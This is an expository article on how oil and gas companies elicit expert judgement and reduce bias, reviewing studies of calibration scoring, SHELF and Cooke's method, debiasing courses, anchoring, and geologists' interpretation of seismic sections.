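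Suppose two engineers each give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for ten old fields. The first engineer's 90% ranges contain eight of the true values, four on each side of her medians, and one value falls beyond each end. Her calibration score is 0.83. The second engineer's ranges contain four, with three beyond each end, and his score is about 0.002. His information score would have to be more than 400 times the first engineer's to make up for this, so he has almost no influence on the result. His hit rate of 40% is no worse than those of the professionals in Begg's courses.

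This gives experts a strong incentive to make their ranges wide enough, and no one has to decide who counts as the best expert. But the scores can also exaggerate small differences. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts gave equally narrow ranges, chance alone would give one at least twice the other's weight about half the time, and at least ten times the weight about one time in ten.

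O'Hagan also objects that a formula's result doesn't represent anybody's beliefs. He cites a finding by French that no fixed formula for combining opinions can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements. These objections may not matter to a company if the formula's forecasts are good.

In practice, the protocols overlap. SHELF's software now includes methods for combining distributions mathematically, and Hanea and colleagues note that later descriptions of the protocol allow an average if the group can't agree.

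### Evidence that a protocol works

O'Hagan says that nobody can tell which of the leading protocols is the most accurate. A proper experiment would need many experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, and enough questions in their own field whose answers eventually become known. He says such experiments have seemed impractical. Most of the psychological evidence concerns one small step at a time and comes from non-experts, often students.

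Cooke's protocol has the most evidence behind it, because its test questions provide data on performance in every study. Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis of 322 experts in 63 professional studies, in which performance weights were usually better calibrated and more informative than equal weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) added 16 recent studies to an earlier set of 33. The usual check is to calculate the weights from some of the test questions and see how well they predict the answers to the rest. This is a fair test of the weights, but O'Hagan points out that it doesn't test them on the questions the company wanted answered. If the test questions are easier or more familiar, the experts who do best on them may not do best on the real ones.

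These studies compare one formula with another, so they don't show whether either beats a discussion. Williams and colleagues tested that in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), using an elicitation for a clinical trial. SHELF, the discussion method, scored best, ahead of Cooke's weights and equal weights, and all three beat the individual experts. But there were only three experts, fewer than either protocol recommends, and Hanea and colleagues call the results "very preliminary".

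Experts estimated survival in a trial of a cell therapy for children and young adults with leukaemia, and *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* compared their estimates with longer follow-up. At 24 months, 66% of the patients were alive (95% confidence interval 54% to 76%). The most optimistic expert was almost exactly right and the others were too low, so any average that gave the others some weight would also have been too low. However, the estimates were generally close, and the confidence interval means the true survival rate could be lower than 66%.

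Recent reviews cover how people use the protocols more than how well they work. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) found that more than half of the clinical trial publications it covered used some version of SHELF. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* found that survival studies also typically started from SHELF, but often changed it considerably and reported few details. Even a convincing test of the full protocol would be weak evidence for a shortened, poorly described version.

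The missing experiment, a comparison of the protocols' calibration, would take weeks of experts' time. If one protocol's 80% ranges contained the truth 80% of the time and another's did so 60% of the time, researchers would need about 80 unrelated quantities for each protocol to have a good chance of detecting the difference. O'Hagan's group produced three distributions in its one-day SHELF workshop, and at that rate 80 would take about 27 days. IDEA would take about four days at the usually recommended rate of about 20 questions a day. Questions answered by the same panel tend to share errors, so both protocols would need more questions and more days.

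Oil companies are better placed than most to pay for a trial of elicitation protocols. They have hundreds of old fields with known production, engineers who need the practice, and a great deal of money at stake. A company could hide the names of the fields, give each panel only the data available when the project was approved, and assign the panels to protocols at random. It could start by comparing equal weights with performance weights, which is the least expensive comparison because both can use the same private answers.

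## Training experts and reviewing their interpretations

Companies don't run a full elicitation for every estimate, so they also try to train their staff to resist biases. In the petroleum industry this usually means a short course in which a consultant describes the biases, demonstrates them with general questions and suggests remedies. Consultants work confidentially and rarely publish results, so Welsh, Begg and Bratvold (2007), in *Efficacy of Bias Awareness in Debiasing Oil and Gas Judgments*, tested a course of this kind.

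### Three hours of lectures

The participants were 51 final-year petroleum engineering students. They spent up to 45 minutes on a questionnaire that asked for 80% ranges for ten quantities, such as daily US oil imports. It also included the question about world oil reserves that Begg has used with professionals. Immediately afterwards, the students attended three hours of lectures on biases, then answered the range and reserves questions again.

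The lectures offered three remedies for overconfidence: widening every range, thinking of reasons why the value might fall outside it, and starting with a best guess. They offered only one remedy for anchoring, moving the estimate further from the anchor.

Before the lectures, an average of 2.6 of each student's ten ranges contained the true value. Afterwards 4.7 did, compared with the eight expected from a well-calibrated person. The change is too large to be luck, although the true average gain could plausibly be from about one range to about three. The students' later score was slightly better than that of a sample of industry staff, who had averaged 4.2 on the same questions. If the students' errors followed a bell curve centred on the truth, their ranges became about 1.9 times as wide, and would have to double again for eight to contain the true value.

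It is less clear that the lectures caused the improvement, because there was no untrained comparison group. Nobody told the students the answers between the two tests, as Welsh and colleagues point out, but the students had three hours to reconsider their first answers and might have given wider ranges the second time without any lectures. The second test also came straight after the course, so it can't show whether they would still give wider ranges at work six months later. A company could avoid the first problem by randomly assigning half its staff to take the test before the course and the other half after it, so that nobody answers the same questions twice.

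### Why it paid to stay near the anchor

The lectures made no reliable difference to anchoring. Among the 44 students who gave valid answers to the reserves question both before and after the course, those who saw the high anchor gave much higher estimates each time than those who saw the low one.

The students who stayed closest to the anchor were the most accurate. The correlation between closeness to the anchor and closeness to the truth was 0.98 before the lectures and 0.79 after them. This happened because the anchors were half and one and a half times the researched value of 1,148 billion barrels. A student who copied either anchor would miss by 574 billion, compared with almost 6,900 billion for a student who ignored the anchor and guessed 8,000 billion.

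Part of that correlation is an arithmetic effect. A guess of 8,000 billion is far from the truth and from both anchors, so a few guesses that large could produce a correlation close to 1 even if staying near the anchor made no difference to everyone else's accuracy. But it is still true that moving away from an anchor helps only if you know which side of it the truth lies on. A student who saw 1,722 billion and moved up to 2,000 billion would have followed the advice and made her estimate worse.

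An engineer estimating the recovery from a familiar type of field may know which way to adjust from an anchor. Welsh and colleagues suggest that the technique could work for such people, but they didn't test it on them. Any test should measure whether the estimates become more accurate, since an estimate can be far from the anchor and still be wrong.

### Feedback, counterarguments and repeated comparisons

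Repeated feedback has better support as a remedy for overconfidence. A trainer asks people to answer a batch of questions with ranges, shows them how many of their ranges contained the true value, and then sets another batch. According to Welsh and colleagues, researchers widely accept this as the best method, but short industry courses rarely have time for it.

The score from one batch of ten questions is noisy. A perfectly calibrated engineer will get all ten right about 11% of the time, and might then wrongly conclude that she should narrow her ranges. A trainer should therefore add up the scores over several batches. The feedback mainly teaches people how wide to make their ranges, which doesn't help an engineer whose ranges are centred too high.

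Another remedy, "considering the opposite", asks people for reasons why their first answer might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that this reduced anchoring. Welsh and colleagues object that it assumes the person asking already knows the truth, and so knows whether to ask why the anchor is too high or why it is too low, but that person could ask both questions. Griffin and Gilovich, in *Explaining Human Judgment Failures*, similarly recommend asking why a value might lie above the upper limit of a range and why it might lie below the lower one. An engineer might answer that a field could do worse than expected because hidden faults divide it into compartments, or better because the sandstone continues beyond the last well. As with alternative explanations, two or three reasons in each direction are probably enough.

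The psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem" applies the same idea to a team. The members imagine that their plan has failed, spend two minutes writing down why, and then each give their reasons, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite evidence that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. The exercise also lets people voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. An exploration team could imagine that the well was dry. More criticisms don't automatically lead to better probabilities, so the team would still have to decide how likely each cause of failure is.

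Welsh, Begg and others also developed More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE), a computer-based method that works out a person's range from many comparisons instead of asking for it directly. The computer repeatedly shows two values and asks which is closer to the truth and how sure the person is. If an engineer says that a field's volume is closer to 40 million barrels than to 90 million, she must think it is below 65 million, the halfway point. Because the values keep changing, no single one should act as a strong anchor, but the limits the computer starts with could still influence her. MOLE's developers have reported better ranges from it than from direct questions, but a trial by other researchers on petroleum staff would be more convincing.

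### What effective interpreters do

These exercises improve numbers, but they don't help a geologist read an ambiguous image. In 2012, Bond and three colleagues looked for habits that did, using the 184 participants in the 2007 seismic experiment who had a good knowledge of structural geology. Bond, Johnson and Ellis, in *Structural model creation*, give the results:

| What the drawing showed | Participants | Share who found inversion |
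|---|---|---|
| Thought about how the structure evolved | 18 | 94% |
| Arrows or labels | 61 | 51% |
| Horizons | 118 | 45% |
| Written description | 25 | 44% |
| Faults and other features | 170 | 37% |

Evidence of thought about evolution included numbered events and sketches of successive stages. Of the 18 who considered evolution, 17 (94%) answered correctly. The reported odds ratio for this technique was about 40, which Bond and colleagues misread as making a correct answer more than 40 times more likely. An odds ratio compares odds rather than success rates. The 18 had odds of 17 to 1, so the others' odds were about 0.4 to 1, a success rate of roughly 30%. Those who considered evolution therefore succeeded about three times as often, which is still a very large difference.

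People may have drawn the sketches because they had already found the answer. Inversion happens in two stages, so someone who has recognised it has much more history to draw than someone who sees a single thrust. To find out whether thinking about evolution improves interpretations, researchers had to ask people to do it.

### Asking for the geological history

Macrae and three colleagues, including Bond, did this after finding a similar pattern in their survey of 444 experienced geoscientists. The survey used a real section from the North Sea whose true structure was unknown, so they asked five leading experts to interpret it and name the key features of their interpretations. Each participant's score was the number of key features shared with the closest expert. The average score was 2.8, while the experts had named six to nine features each. People who wrote about geological time had about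 4.5 times the odds of a higher score, after adjusting for their background and other techniques. Five of the 444 described how the whole section had evolved, and 57% wrote nothing about its evolution.

The researchers recruited 49 geoscientists from four oil and gas companies. Managers who didn't know the hypothesis divided them into two groups at random, while trying to keep experience roughly equal. Everyone had 35 minutes to interpret the North Sea section. The control group was told simply to interpret the whole image, while the other group was told to focus on the section's geological evolution and summarise it in writing.

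| | Control group | Evolution group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 25 |
| Median experience | 20.5 years | 14 years |
| Median time taken | 30 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Average score | 2.54 | 4.12 |

The evolution group scored 62% higher, despite having less experience and taking less time. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 500 experiments. The sample was small, so the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 120%.

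This experiment is the strongest evidence that a simple instruction can improve how working geoscientists interpret a seismic section. The main doubt is about the scores, which measure agreement with leading experts, who could all be wrong about the same feature. The written summary may also have raised scores without improving anybody's thinking. For example, someone who writes that salt moved before the fault did has named two features, while a colleague with the same idea may have drawn them too vaguely to get credit. Macrae scored the survey drawings, and colleagues checked a sample. In the workshops, a summary could have revealed which group a drawing came from. A repeat could use an artificial section with a known answer and hide the summaries from the scorers.

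In a questionnaire afterwards, 83% of the control group said they had considered the geological evolution, but the researchers found evidence of it in only one drawing. A reviewer who asks interpreters whether they considered how a structure evolved will therefore usually hear yes, so she should ask to see their sketches.

### Undoing the deformation

Restoring the section is a more rigorous version of the same idea. The interpreter undoes the deformation step by step until the layers return to their original positions. Most sediment settles in nearly flat, continuous layers, so the restored layers should be roughly flat and fit together if the interpretation is correct.

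Suppose a block of rock drops 300 metres along a fault while the crust stretches. New sediment then covers both sides, and later shortening pushes the block back up by 100 metres. A layer from before the stretching now sits 200 metres lower in the block than on the other side of the fault. A layer from between the two movements sits 100 metres higher. The geologist would restore the section like this:

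1. She removes any sediment deposited after the last movement.
2. She slides the block down 100 metres. The upper layer now lines up across the fault, but the lower one is 300 metres too low.
3. She removes the upper layer, because it didn't exist during the stretching.
4. She slides the block up 300 metres, and the lower layer lines up too.

A geologist who had interpreted the structure as a simple thrust would get stuck after the second step, because undoing all the shortening would still leave a lower layer in the wrong place. This should make her consider inversion.

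Geologists also check whether a section "balances". Two layers that formed before any deformation should usually have the same length once flattened. If one is 10 kilometres long and the other 11.5, the drawing may be missing a fault or a fold. This check assumes that no rock has entered or left the section. Salt can flow out and strike-slip faults can carry rock sideways through the section, so one that doesn't balance isn't necessarily wrong.

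A section that balances can still be wrong. Macrae describes the standard requirements for a valid section, which include fitting the data, using only structures known from the same area or similar ones, restoring, and balancing. Several interpretations can meet them all. The workshop participants had no time for a formal restoration, so the experiment supports writing a short geological history but doesn't show how much a full restoration would add.

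#### Keeping more than one model

Macrae's five experts each interpreted the North Sea section differently, and all five interpretations fitted the data and obeyed accepted geological rules. They ranged from a curved fault produced by stretching to one with some sideways movement. If leading experts disagree this much, a company that asks one geologist for one model learns very little about the uncertainty.

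Chamberlin recommended in 1890 that scientists develop several hypotheses at once, so that they don't become too attached to any of them. A geologist can then eliminate some of the hypotheses by structural restoration and assign probabilities to the rest.

These probabilities can change a drilling decision. In the earlier example, the prospect was worth $86 million before the cost of the well if the fault sealed and $33 million if it leaked, and the well cost $60 million. If the geologist keeps both models and gives the sealing one a probability of p, the expected value in millions of dollars is

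86p + 33(1 − p)

This exceeds 60 only if p is above about 51%. If she thinks the fault has a 60% chance of sealing, the company should drill, but its expected profit is only $5 million. If she had kept only the sealing model, the expected profit would have appeared to be $26 million. She can also see that evidence about the seal is valuable, because a small change in p could reverse the decision.

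### Changing the work setting

Training relies on people noticing that they may be biased, choosing a suitable remedy and applying it correctly, often when they are tired or short of time. In *How can geologic decision making under uncertainty be improved?*, Wilson, Bond and Shipley think it is more promising to change the setting in which people make decisions, especially with the help of software. A company that adds a compulsory box for the geological history to its interpretation form doesn't have to rely on each geologist remembering to include that history.

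Warning experts about bias can easily fail to prevent it. In Polson and Curtis's study, four experts judged the probability that a fault existed, heard about common biases and had a chance to revise their answers. When they later had to agree on an answer, the group still moved towards the opinion of one member.

Wilson and colleagues also describe how a drone could help a geologist map fractures in a large rock surface. A geologist who has found two sets of fractures may keep flying the drone over similar fractures and miss a third set that runs in another direction. Software could measure the fractures during the flight and suggest a route more likely to reveal other sets. The idea is sensible, but the example is hypothetical and doesn't show that such a system would reduce bias.

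Changing how information is presented can also have unexpected effects. In a 1997 study by Taylor and colleagues, high-school students played the role of a volcanologist and decided how many people to evacuate. Whether the information described the chance of an eruption or the chance that the volcano would stay dormant affected their decisions on paper but not on a computer. Barclay and colleagues later found that this framing also affected decisions on a computer when graphs replaced the text. A company should therefore test a new display on its own staff before assuming that it will help.

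#### Starting with boreholes

The type of data people see first may also matter. Bond and colleagues gave 19 geoscientists, mostly from mining, information from 11 boreholes through the model used to produce the artificial seismic section. In 20 minutes, 13 of them (about 69%) correctly drew inversion, compared with 21% to 23% of those who had interpreted the seismic image.

The researchers suggest that the white space between boreholes made people think. Someone joining two boreholes has to decide which layers connect, but an interpreter can follow a bright band across a seismic image without asking how it got there. All 19 people in the borehole group drew horizons, while only half of the seismic group did. In the seismic group, 34% of those who drew horizons found the inversion, compared with fewer than 10% of those who didn't.

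But the tasks and the groups differed in more than white space. The borehole data identified the rock layers and faults, which seismic interpreters have to work out for themselves. About a quarter of the borehole group had worked mainly on rocks deformed more than once, whereas only 2% of the seismic group named inversion as their main setting. The borehole group had also chosen to attend a workshop on modelling structural evolution, although they did the exercise before the teaching began. Leaving out the seismic drawings that were too unclear to classify raises the seismic group's success rate to 31%, which is still below the borehole group's.

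Bond and colleagues propose showing interpreters the boreholes before the seismic image. A simple test would be to give everyone the same data and randomly vary the order.

### When experience should help

The veterans in Bond's 2007 experiment did no better than the students, but some kinds of experience helped in Macrae's survey. Specialists in structural geology had about three times the odds of a higher score as people with a basic knowledge of it, and those who used seismic images at least weekly had more than twice the odds of those who rarely or never did. Years since a person's highest degree made no clear difference once the analysis included these and other factors, so relevant practice seems to have mattered more than length of career.

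Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuition worked, but they agreed on when intuition becomes reliable. People need an environment with regular patterns and enough opportunity to learn them, with prompt and clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has this skill, because a wrong intuition feels much like a right one.

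Weather forecasters are well placed to learn from feedback. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day gets 365 results a year, each within a day. But her skill may not extend to rarer events. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters predict routine temperature and rain more successfully than hail.

Geologists have some of the same advantages. The rocks contain real patterns, and a seismic image doesn't change while the interpreter studies it. A 1992 review by Shanteau found expertise among soil judges and photo interpreters, who also assess things that stay the same. But Wilson and Shipley (2020), in *On uncertainty in geoscience decision making*, point out that geologists often can't observe or experiment on the processes they study, because those processes take so long.

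Slow feedback is the bigger problem. Suppose a geologist's prospects lead to five wells a year, and 30% of the wells find oil. She gives an 80% range for the volume of each prospect, but only a discovery can test it, so she gets about 1.5 results a year. If her ranges contain the true volume only half the time, she would need about 17 results to have a good chance of learning this, which would take more than 11 years.

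Drilling results can also mislead an interpreter. As Macrae notes, a well can find oil even if the geology differs from what she expected. If she drew a thrust and the company found oil in an inverted structure, she may come away more confident in thrusts. And she learns nothing about the prospects her company decided not to drill.

### The case for trained intuition

Experts need not distrust every quick judgement. Klein and two colleagues found that firefighting commanders usually considered only one course of action. They recognised the type of fire, imagined how their plan would unfold and went ahead if they saw no problem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified a range of signs, some missing from the medical literature.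 A training programme later taught new nurses to look for these signs.

Some petroleum work resembles firefighting, and Kahneman and Klein say that studies of managers on offshore oil installations fit the same model of decision-making. Klein argued in an article that too much deliberation can harm judgement in emergencies such as a gas leak. Griffin and Gilovich replied that most failures in planning oil and gas projects come from too little deliberation. Both views can be right, because people planning a platform have months to check their intuitions, far longer than anyone dealing with a leak.

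One person can also have reliable intuition for some tasks and not for others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. A geologist who has traced thousands of faults may be very good at seeing where one continues through a blurred part of a seismic image. That skill doesn't make her good at judging the chance that the fault seals, since she has rarely been able to check such judgements.

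When the signs are weak, a simple formula often does better than an expert because it weighs them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate than experts in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in eight. In another study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher built a separate formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A geologist who always considers the same five signs of a good seal could write down how much weight she gives each one and check whether her judgement of a new prospect agrees with those weights.

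Companies could also give interpreters faster feedback than drilling provides. They could build artificial seismic sections with known answers, as Bond and her colleagues did, or use old sections from areas where wells have since revealed the structure. An interpreter could work through ten of these in a day, sketching the history of each, giving a probability for every tectonic setting and seeing the answer straight away. The practice would teach her only the patterns the company had included, so the sections would have to be as varied and blurred as the ones she interprets at work.
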